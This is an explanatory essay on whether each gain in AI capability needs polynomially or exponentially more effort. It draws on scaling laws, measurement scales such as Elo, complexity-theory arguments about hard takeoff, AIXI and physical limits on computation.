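# Does each gain in AI capability need polynomially or exponentially more effort, near and beyond human level?

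## The question and why the measuring scale matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems become more capable as their developers put in more effort, meaning computation, data, money or researchers' time. Forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on how fast the effort needed for each further gain grows. Growing budgets could take AI from human level to well beyond it if each gain needs only modestly more effort than the last, but the same budgets would produce slow progress if each gain multiplies the effort needed.

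*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes two possible rates of progress from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The computation available to AI developers, adjusted for better algorithms, has grown exponentially for about a decade. If diminishing returns mean that linear growth in capability takes exponentially more of this computation, progress will be slow. If capability grows in proportion to this computation, capability will also grow exponentially. The report leaves open which will happen and allows for anything in between.

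If each gain in AI capability needs exponentially more effort, that would affect jobs as well as the prospects for superintelligence. *Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, describes a scenario called "AI-Fizzle", in which the costs of data and computation rise so steeply with performance and reliability that people remain more cost-effective than AI for most jobs. They present it as one extreme case among five and don't estimate how likely it is.

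### Training, inference and effective compute

An AI model uses computation, or "compute", in two stages. The first is training, in which a computer runs the model on large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. The second is inference, which means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The developer pays for training once per model, while inference costs money at every use. Developers can also get better answers by using more compute during inference, letting the model reason at length or make many attempts. This is called test-time scaling.

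Training compute and the compute used to run a trained system can partly replace each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, at the same playing strength.

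Raw compute understates the growth in what developers can do, because algorithms improve. Effective compute includes these improvements, so a new method that reaches the same performance with half the computation counts as a doubling. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly factors. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. They call this conservative but warn that the uncertainties in the three factors compound.

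Algorithmic progress is also hard to treat as a simple multiplier, because some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new algorithm as the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an older one, and lets that factor vary with the size of the run. A measured gain can appear to grow over the years only because the runs have grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the usual formula, capability equals algorithms times training compute, is misspecified for this reason. It adds that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were scaling up, and might find others if compute stopped growing. The tenfold figure therefore describes a period in which hardware and algorithms advanced together, and it would be risky to assume that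 the threefold algorithmic part would continue unchanged if hardware spending stalled.

### Polynomial and exponential effort

Suppose that some rule assigns a number to how capable a system is. Such a rule is a capability scale; an error rate, a chess rating and the length of task a system can complete are all examples. Effort is polynomial if the total cost of reaching level n grows as a fixed power of n, such as its square or cube:

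cost = c × nᵏ

Effort is exponential if each equal step up the scale multiplies the cost by the same factor b:

cost = c × bⁿ

If effort grows with the cube of the capability level, level 20 takes 2³ = 8 times as much effort as level 10. If effort doubles with each level, it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much. Going from level 20 to level 40 multiplies the effort by 8 again under the cubic rule, but by about a million under the doubling rule.

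How much a system improves each year depends on how fast the developer's compute grows, as well as on how much compute each level of capability requires. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, in line with DeepMind's estimate, and the system starts at level 10. If the compute required rises with the cube of the level, the level is multiplied each year by the cube root of ten, about 2.15, so the system reaches about level 21.5 after one year. If each level requires ten times as much compute as the last, the system gains one level a year and reaches level 11.

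| Year | Budget (start = 1) | Level under cubic effort | Level if each step costs tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.5 | 11 |
| 2 | 100 | 46.4 | 12 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 13 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 464 | 15 |

This gives the same two cases as DeepMind's analysis, but capability need not grow in strict proportion to effective compute for progress to be exponential over time. The effective compute required can grow as any fixed power of capability, and a higher power only lowers capability's growth rate.

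The labels "polynomial" and "exponential" are less useful for predicting the next few years than the table suggests. Suppose cost grows as the tenth power of the level in a steep polynomial case, and doubles with each level in a mild exponential case. With the same tenfold annual budget growth, the polynomial case gains about 26 percent a year and the exponential case about 3.3 levels a year. Starting from level 10, both reach about level 20 after three years, and the exponential case is ahead until then. Over a short range of data the two can look much alike, and the constants matter more than the class of curve.

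Both results also assume that budgets keep multiplying. If the budget grew by only a fixed sum each year, progress would slow even under cubic effort. AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress by raising the growth rate of effective compute.

### The same curve on two scales

So far, "level" has no fixed scale. Suppose each level takes twice as much effort as the one before, and level n is relabeled 2ⁿ. Levels 10, 11 and 12 become 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. Effort was proportional to 2ⁿ, so it is now proportional to the new label. Exponential growth has become linear, although the systems and the effort each one takes are unchanged. Relabeling can also turn polynomial growth into exponential growth. If effort grows as the cube of the level, and each level is relabeled with its base-2 logarithm, every unit step on the new scale multiplies the effort by eight.

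Elo ratings, which rank players of chess and other games, are a real example of this. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 60 points to a program's rating. Each doubling then multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by 10^0.15, or about 1.41, and two doublings multiply them by about 2. Ignoring draws, a program that starts level with its opponent would win about 59 percent of games with twice the compute and 67 percent with four times as much.

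Each additional 60 Elo points requires twice as much compute, so effort grows exponentially with Elo rating. The same effort grows only polynomially with the odds of winning, because compute grows as the square of the odds.

The illustrative figure is close to one that Neumann and Gros (2022) measured in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained many versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns a board game by playing against itself, on Connect Four and Pentago. In both games, playing strength (the quantity whose ratio between two players gives the odds of winning) rose as compute to the power 0.55, or about 66 Elo points per doubling of compute. Neumann and Gros also show that a rating that rises with the logarithm of compute is mathematically equivalent to a strength that rises as a power of compute, and they remark that researchers had sometimes overlooked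 such power laws because they plotted Elo.

In his study of the board game Hex, Jones describes the compute needed as "exponential in the desired performance". This is right for Elo ratings, which rose by 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute in his fit. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and the same fit means that the odds of winning rose slightly faster than compute. Returns to compute therefore appear to diminish steeply when performance is measured in Elo, but not at all when it is measured by the odds of winning.

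In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats the choice of scale as a general obstacle to measuring AI progress. He argues that even if researchers agreed on what intelligence is and ranked all AI systems in the same order, they would still have to decide which numbers to attach to the ranking, and the shape of any progress curve depends on that decision. For example, progress in computer chess has been roughly linear when measured in Elo, but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed player. Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which measure is more natural.

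He gives reliability as another example. One engineer might record the percentage of tasks a system gets right, and another the average time it runs before it fails. If the system improves from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, the first engineer sees a gain of 9 points and then 0.9, so progress appears to slow. The second engineer, counting time in tasks, sees the average rise from 10 tasks per failure to 100 to 1,000. If the system became perfect, the percentage would stop at 100 while the other measure went to infinity.

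### Two pictures of current progress

The problem affects the two measures most often used to summarise recent progress. One is a combined test score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method that places models and tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The research institute Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that the top score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. The other measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, and it has grown exponentially.

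These trends are consistent. Epoch AI notes that when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to the horizon growing about sevenfold a year. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* concludes that the two graphs are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither really measures capability.

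Its argument rests on the distinction in measurement theory between interval and ratio scales. Describing progress as steady or accelerating requires an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, as with seconds on a clock. Calling a system "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Task length is a ratio scale for time, but not necessarily for capability. According to the same essay, if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from the model Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it.

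Some writers treat task length as a direct measure of capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from a seven-month doubling in task length and infers that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year", which would make them about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The arithmetic is correct for task length, but applying it to capability needs a separate argument, and the paper acknowledges that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

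### What could fix a scale

The forum post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that the logarithm of effective compute is the most informative scale for intelligence, though it accepts that any scale that preserves the ranking is formally valid. As effective compute grows, the success rate on a typical test rises from under 10 percent to over 90 percent along an S-shaped curve. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, these curves are symmetrical and have similar widths, averaging about one tenfold increase in compute. Some IQ tests are based on curves of the same form for people, so the post equates a tenfold increase in training compute with very roughly 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100. At 50 points per tenfold increase, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases.

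A reader of the post objected that test designers choose the difficulty so that models neither fail everything nor pass everything at once, so the curves would look much the same at any speed of progress. The proposal is also somewhat circular, because if capability is defined as the logarithm of effective compute, exponential effort follows by definition and no evidence could count against it. The S-curves can also be read as showing polynomial rather than exponential effort. When a success rate rises from 10 to 90 percent, the odds of success rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. If that takes ten times the compute, the odds have grown nearly as the square of the compute.

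Economic value looks more promising, since money has a true zero and people care about it directly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used both kinds of scale in *Three Observations*, a post of February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". Together, these claims imply that value eventually rises faster than any fixed power of the resources. That conclusion is very optimistic, and Altman's company sells AI. Money is also a flawed measure of capability. Altman wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so revenue reflects scarcity and competition as well as capability.

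Counting the tasks a system can newly solve avoids the use of prices, but the count depends on who chooses the tasks and how many there are at each level of difficulty. The odds of winning have a clear meaning wherever there is an opponent, but using them as a scale requires that players can be ranked in a single order. Jones notes that Elo ratings are uninformative for a game like rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another.

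Some comparisons don't require a scale of capability. We can compare the compute needed to build two named systems, or to reach the level of an average player and that of the world champion, and the ratio stays the same whatever numbers we assign to those levels. We also don't need a scale to tell whether a system can do a particular job for less than a person's wage. But we do need one to ask how much compute it would take to go as far beyond the champion as the champion is beyond the average player, because "as far" assumes a way to measure the distance between levels.

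### Steepness, ceilings and running costs

Arguments about diminishing returns often conflate three questions: how steeply the required effort rises with capability, whether capability has a ceiling, and how much it costs to run a system at a level developers have already reached. Answering one may not settle the others.

How steep a curve is doesn't determine whether it has a ceiling. Progress on a steep curve can be slow but never end, and a gentle curve can stop abruptly. In Neumann and Gros's Connect Four experiments, ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute right up to perfect play, then went flat because no better move existed. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling is far away.

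Ord distinguishes ceilings on intelligence itself from lower ones set by the available energy and matter, silicon chips, neural networks as a method, or missing training data. A better method could lift some of these ceilings but not others. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least counting large collections of AI systems working together. They add that diminishing returns or hard limits on effective compute may determine how far it gets.

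The effort curve describes what it takes to reach a capability level for the first time. Running costs are separate, because once a developer has trained a model, each further use costs only inference. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Running costs would fall this way even if the most advanced systems stopped improving.

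They name two reasons why actual savings could be smaller. More advanced systems may need much more compute to run, and a large share of useful work may require them. In contests such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI also leads both attackers and defenders to use more of it. The comparison is simpler for most employers. A firm that wants its invoices checked needs a system good enough to do that, and the price of that system can keep falling while the cost of the next frontier advance rises.

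## What complexity theory and physics rule out

Computational complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many important problems, every known exact method needs exponentially more computation as the problem grows. Some writers infer that intelligence must also be exponentially hard to increase, and that AI will therefore get only slightly beyond human level or take a very long time to go further. Physics also limits how much computation can be performed with a given amount of energy and how quickly any system can learn from the world.

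### Naam's argument

The technologist Ramez Naam made a well-known version of this argument in two blog posts against the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself to godlike intelligence almost overnight. The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes the posts at length and disputes them in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

Naam defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, and supposes that designers at level 1 can build an AI at level 2. The difficulty of designing a mind rises with its level, perhaps as the square or the cube, perhaps exponentially. He considers exponential growth quite likely, because many real problems, such as modelling quantum systems, are exponentially hard. The new AI is a better researcher than its makers, but its successor is harder to build than it was. If difficulty grows faster than ability, each generation improves on the last by less.

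Suppose each generation has the same time and hardware, and does an amount of work proportional to its level. If difficulty grows with the square of the level, successive generations reach levels 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and approach 4 without reaching it. If each level is four times as hard as the one before, they approach about 2.7. A reader of Naam's blog graphed several difficulty curves, and Naam reports that with almost every nonlinear one, the levels converged in this way.

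The ceiling in this model comes from two assumptions that have little to do with complexity theory. One is that hardware stays fixed, apart from whatever the AI designs for itself. Branwen objects that a capable agent could acquire more hardware, and if compute grew exponentially, capability would keep rising even if each gain took exponentially more effort.

The other assumption is that every generation designs its successor from scratch. Branwen points out that an AI could copy itself and start from the level it has already reached. If each generation only has to do the work of improving on that level, the ceiling disappears, even on fixed hardware. Progress is then steady if difficulty grows with the square of the level. If difficulty grows exponentially, the level rises roughly with the logarithm of time, so progress slows but never stops. Naam's argument is therefore a reason to doubt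 an overnight takeoff, but not to expect a maximum level of intelligence.

### Worst cases and the travelling salesman

Naam gives the travelling salesman problem as one example of an exponential problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of a set of cities once. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and twenty allow about 60 million billion. Better methods avoid checking every route, but the best-known exact method with a guaranteed running time still takes about twice as long for each added city. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

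This problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer quickly, meaning in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for all of NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question.

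NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case, including inputs an adversary has chosen to be difficult. Branwen argues that the case against superhuman AI goes wrong by ignoring this. He reconstructs that case as a series of claims: most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so agents can solve only small instances of them, and the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals and gain only slightly larger rewards. He thinks each of these claims is doubtful or false.

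Typical instances can be much easier than the worst case. Researchers have found provably shortest tours for up to 85,900 cities, far beyond what the doubling rule would allow. Approximate answers are even easier to find. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a case where much of the difficulty of proving a route the shortest lay in the last fraction of a percent. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be even 0.01% shorter. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

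These successes don't carry over to every task. Algorithms can exploit the regular structure of towns on a map, but cryptographers look for problems in which even a typical instance is hard. For some NP-hard problems, such as finding the largest group in a network whose members are all connected to each other, complexity theorists have shown that finding even a rough approximation is NP-hard. Genewein and colleagues list two things as open research questions, namely which classes of problem allow good approximations and how to predict this.

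Good approximations also limit how much superhuman intelligence can help. If existing software already comes within 0.05 percent of the shortest tour, no future system can shorten the tour by more than that. This limit exists because the tour is already nearly optimal, and it has little to do with NP-hardness.

### Constant factors and small advantages

Complexity classes leave out constant factors, so a method that always takes a million times as long as another belongs to the same class. Branwen argues that better code and specialised chips can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude, enough for it to solve problems twice as large, or even ten or more times as large.

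This reply is strong if difficulty grows polynomially. When running time rises with the square of a problem's size, a thousandfold speed-up makes it possible to solve problems about 32 times as large. The reply is much weaker when each added element doubles the running time, because the same speed-up then adds only about ten elements. Slower exponential growth weakens it less. If each added element raised the running time by 1 percent, the same speed-up would add nearly 700 elements.

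Branwen also argues that small advantages can have large consequences. The chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016, against a peak of about 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. At those ratings, Komodo should score about 94 percent in single games and win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes could gain a major advantage, because shipping profit margins are thin.

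This reply is convincing for contests, but it concerns the value of a lead, not the effort needed to get one. It is also less convincing outside competition. For example, slightly more accurate medical diagnoses help only slightly more patients.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who can make progress on them need never worry about finding work. Branwen replies that chess and Go are computationally hard in the same sense, and that programs still surpassed people at both.

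Mathematics now looks like a poor example. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used its model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a foundational unsolved problem. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the check and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

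Myhrvold's inference fails because computational hardness limits people too. Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, notes that if P and NP differ, the resulting limit plausibly applies to brains as well as computers. To outperform people, a machine would only need better rules of thumb than theirs, even if it couldn't solve every NP problem quickly.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many claims about exponential difficulty also depend on unproven conjectures, and AI systems may recently have overturned one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT. In this problem, an algorithm must decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. The hypothesis is that for some fixed c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least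 2^(cn) in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would still hold if the best algorithm took only slightly less than exponential time.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic followed with its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a long-running blog about the field, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out a polynomial factor, it is

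2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which would refute the hypothesis. The running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the P versus NP question would remain open.

Such an algorithm would have almost no practical effect. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is 0.97n. It falls to 0.5n only when the number of variables has 78 digits.

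Experts have not yet settled whether the proofs are correct. OpenAI says it checked its proof in Lean, and researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali have posted simpler follow-up proofs. The blogger considers the hypothesis "toast", although he hasn't verified the proof himself. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine the proof, but Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they warned against treating their involvement as certification. The news article *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (7 November 2026) described the verdict as pending, and in December Eurasia Review still described the results as claims.

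The outcome matters a great deal to theorists. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need further examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. For AI forecasts, the episode is mainly a warning that a widely used assumption about exponential difficulty can be wrong. Even if this assumption is wrong, large 3-SAT problems are no easier to solve in practice than before.

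### Learning human-like intelligence

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer who has access to error-free examples of how humans behave in different situations, and who may use any learning method. She must find a program of limited size that matches human behaviour noticeably better than chance. They argue that an efficient general method for this task would also solve NP-hard problems efficiently with the help of randomness, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

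The proof assumes very little about how situations and behaviours are related, so at most it rules out a method that would work for every possible relation between them. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured relation, and the proof gives no reason to think that it is among the hard ones. Michael Guerzhoy makes this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). He adds that repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of the inductive biases of real learning systems, the built-in tendencies that make some patterns easier for them to learn than others.

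Guerzhoy's objection seems right, and it is the same point about worst cases that applies to the travelling salesman problem. Language models already predict human text far better than chance, so at least that part of human behaviour isn't intractable to learn. The theorem would also be an odd basis for a ceiling at human level, because it concerns how hard it is to reach that level.

### A theoretical upper bound

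Other theorists have tried to define the most intelligent agent possible and work downwards from there. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote the DeepMind report on superintelligence, proposed a universal measure of intelligence in 2007. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones:

score = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

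An environment μ is a simulated world with a rule for giving rewards. V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

AIXI, Hutter's mathematically defined agent, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. It updates these probabilities as observations arrive and chooses the actions with the greatest expected long-run reward. Other agents can beat it in particular environments, but none has a higher weighted average. AIXI's prediction method also sets a limit on learning because, as Genewein and colleagues explain, no system can make fewer prediction errors than it does on average over all computable environments.

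No computer can run AIXI exactly. It would have to evaluate infinitely many programs, including some that never finish, and no general procedure can identify those in advance. Computers can run approximations that improve with more compute, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains in intelligence. One reason is that a brute-force search tries every program up to a certain length, so each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, while the environments it adds carry only half the weight of those added by the previous bit.

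This applies only to brute-force search, a very wasteful method, so it doesn't prove that intelligence takes exponential effort. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that advances come from heuristics and learned shortcuts that reduce the search. Brute force therefore gives an upper bound on the effort required, and nobody has shown that cleverer methods must take as much.

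Gains in a Legg-Hutter score must eventually shrink, however much effort goes in, because the scale has a maximum of 1. Nobody can compute the score exactly, so we don't know how far people fall short of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in ours.

### Physical limits and headroom

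Physics limits computation more concretely. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s uses roughly a trillionth of a joule for each arithmetic operation. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, which is only a guess, the chip uses about 300,000 times the minimum. A computer that erased fewer bits per operation could use even less energy than that minimum.

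The brain also uses far more energy than the Landauer minimum. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses Ajeya Cotra's estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 30 years, this is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. On these figures, the brain is about 50 times as energy-efficient as the chip but, with the same guess about erased bits, still uses several thousand times the minimum. Each of these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but errors of that size would not change the conclusion that physics allows computers more energy-efficient than the brain.

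The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can communicate. A signal needs at least a microsecond to cross a data centre 300 metres wide, and in that time a one-gigahertz processor completes 1,000 cycles. This delay makes it harder to build ever larger systems that work as one machine. However, the fastest nerve signals travel at only about 100 metres a second, so computers still have a large advantage over brains despite this limit.

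Slow experiments may be a greater obstacle in practice. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however intelligent the researchers are, unless they can simulate the result accurately enough. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that such delays would slow technological progress, but still expect AI to make a century's worth of progress possible in under a decade.

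Forecasting chaotic systems is a clear case of exponential effort, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecast double every two days, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for only two more days, and a ten-day extension needs measurements 32 times as precise. More intelligence can't remove this limit. Branwen suggests that an agent can sometimes control what it can't predict or handle well, as when a warehouse owner paints lines on the floor so that robots can always track their position, though the atmosphere is harder to control than a warehouse.

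Developers will run short of electricity, chips and money long before they reach the limits of physics. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stopped them. Assuming that algorithms keep improving in step with hardware, they add a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, for a ten-million-fold increase in effective compute. That would raise capability about 215-fold if the compute needed grows with the cube of capability, but by only seven levels if each level needs ten times as much compute as the last.

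Better algorithms might extend this range. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that AI systems learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, by comparing the 10²⁴ operations of human learning with 10²⁹ for training GPT-6. GPT-6 didn't yet exist, so the second figure was an extrapolation from past trends. The comparison also assumes that GPT-6 would be as capable as a person. The result is therefore closer to an illustration than a measurement.

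They also argue that the brain is far from the best possible learner. Neurons can't implement some useful algorithms, including ones that reuse the same connection strengths in many places. If the best balance between compute and data is the same for brains as for artificial networks, a brain would need about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides to make the best use of its computing power. That assumption is doubtful because brains and artificial networks learn differently.

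### No ceiling at human level

None of these theorems or physical limits singles out human intelligence as a maximum. Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI would stall there, because several separate obstacles would all have to prove insurmountable at exactly that point. They think it more likely, though with low confidence, that progress will either level off before human level or continue fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence. They allow that an "abstraction barrier" gives some support to a stop at human level, since systems trained on human data may be unable to form their own abstractions. Such a barrier would be a limitation of particular training methods, and experiments would have to show whether it exists. Complexity theory and physics leave room above human level, but we can't work out from them how much effort it would take to get there.

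## Scaling experiments and the price of lower error

Theory doesn't settle how much effort each gain takes, but researchers can measure it. In a scaling experiment, they train many versions of one kind of system, varying its size, training data and compute, and record how well each version performs. They then fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The best test of a scaling law is whether it correctly predicts how a larger system will perform before anyone has trained it.

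### The first scaling laws for language models

Most scaling laws for language models describe loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent, and a loss of 2 to about 14 percent.

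Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied transformers, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and they trained them on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The shape of a network hardly mattered. They could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. Scale mattered much more. When they divided compute well between model size and training, the loss L followed a power law in compute C, with a constant C₀:

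L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰). The exponents for parameters and data were 0.076 and 0.095, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters if data is plentiful, or about 1,500 times as much data if the model is large enough.

These returns are poor, but the formula held while compute grew by a factor of about 100 million. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to this regularity, which let developers use small, cheap models to predict the performance of very expensive ones.

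### Reducible loss

Kaplan's formula can't hold forever, because it implies that enough compute would bring the loss to zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor would have some loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included such a floor. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

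L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. If a developer chooses N and D to minimise the loss for a given amount of compute, both reducible terms fall in proportion to compute raised to the power −γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). Hoffmann's coefficients, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, give γ = 0.155. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 88 times as much compute.

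Those coefficients were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula. It found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding in the published paper had made the fit worse. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected coefficients, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, give γ = 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, less than the original coefficients implied.

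| Fitted law | Loss | One halving | Two halvings | Three halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | total | 1 million × compute | 1 trillion × | 10¹⁸ × |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | reducible | 88 × | 7,700 × | 680,000 × |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | reducible | 49 × | 2,400 × | 120,000 × |

Whether this effort is polynomial or exponential depends on the choice of scale, as with Elo ratings. Under Kaplan's law, compute grows as the 20th power of 1/L, where L is the loss, but exponentially with the number of times the loss is halved. In the corrected fit, compute grows as roughly the 5.6th power of one over the reducible loss.

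The difference between a million and 49 comes largely from including or excluding the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. Halving the other 0.15, the reducible loss, would lower the total by only about 4 percent. But nobody has measured the floor directly. The original fit put it at 1.69, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. Claims about how much loss is left to remove are therefore less certain than the smooth curves suggest.

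Besides more compute, lowering error takes more parameters and more data. In the corrected fit, each halving takes about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much data. Three halvings beyond Chinchilla would take roughly 400 trillion tokens. If data runs out first, extra compute can still go into a larger model, but the third term of the formula stops shrinking.

### The scaling paradox

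Ord contrasts the success of scaling with its poor returns in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. He points out that accuracy, defined as one over the loss, grows only as the 20th root of compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute raises it by only about 41 percent. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow as a 20th power. GPT-3 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most fields, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement, so they wouldn't find one impressive.

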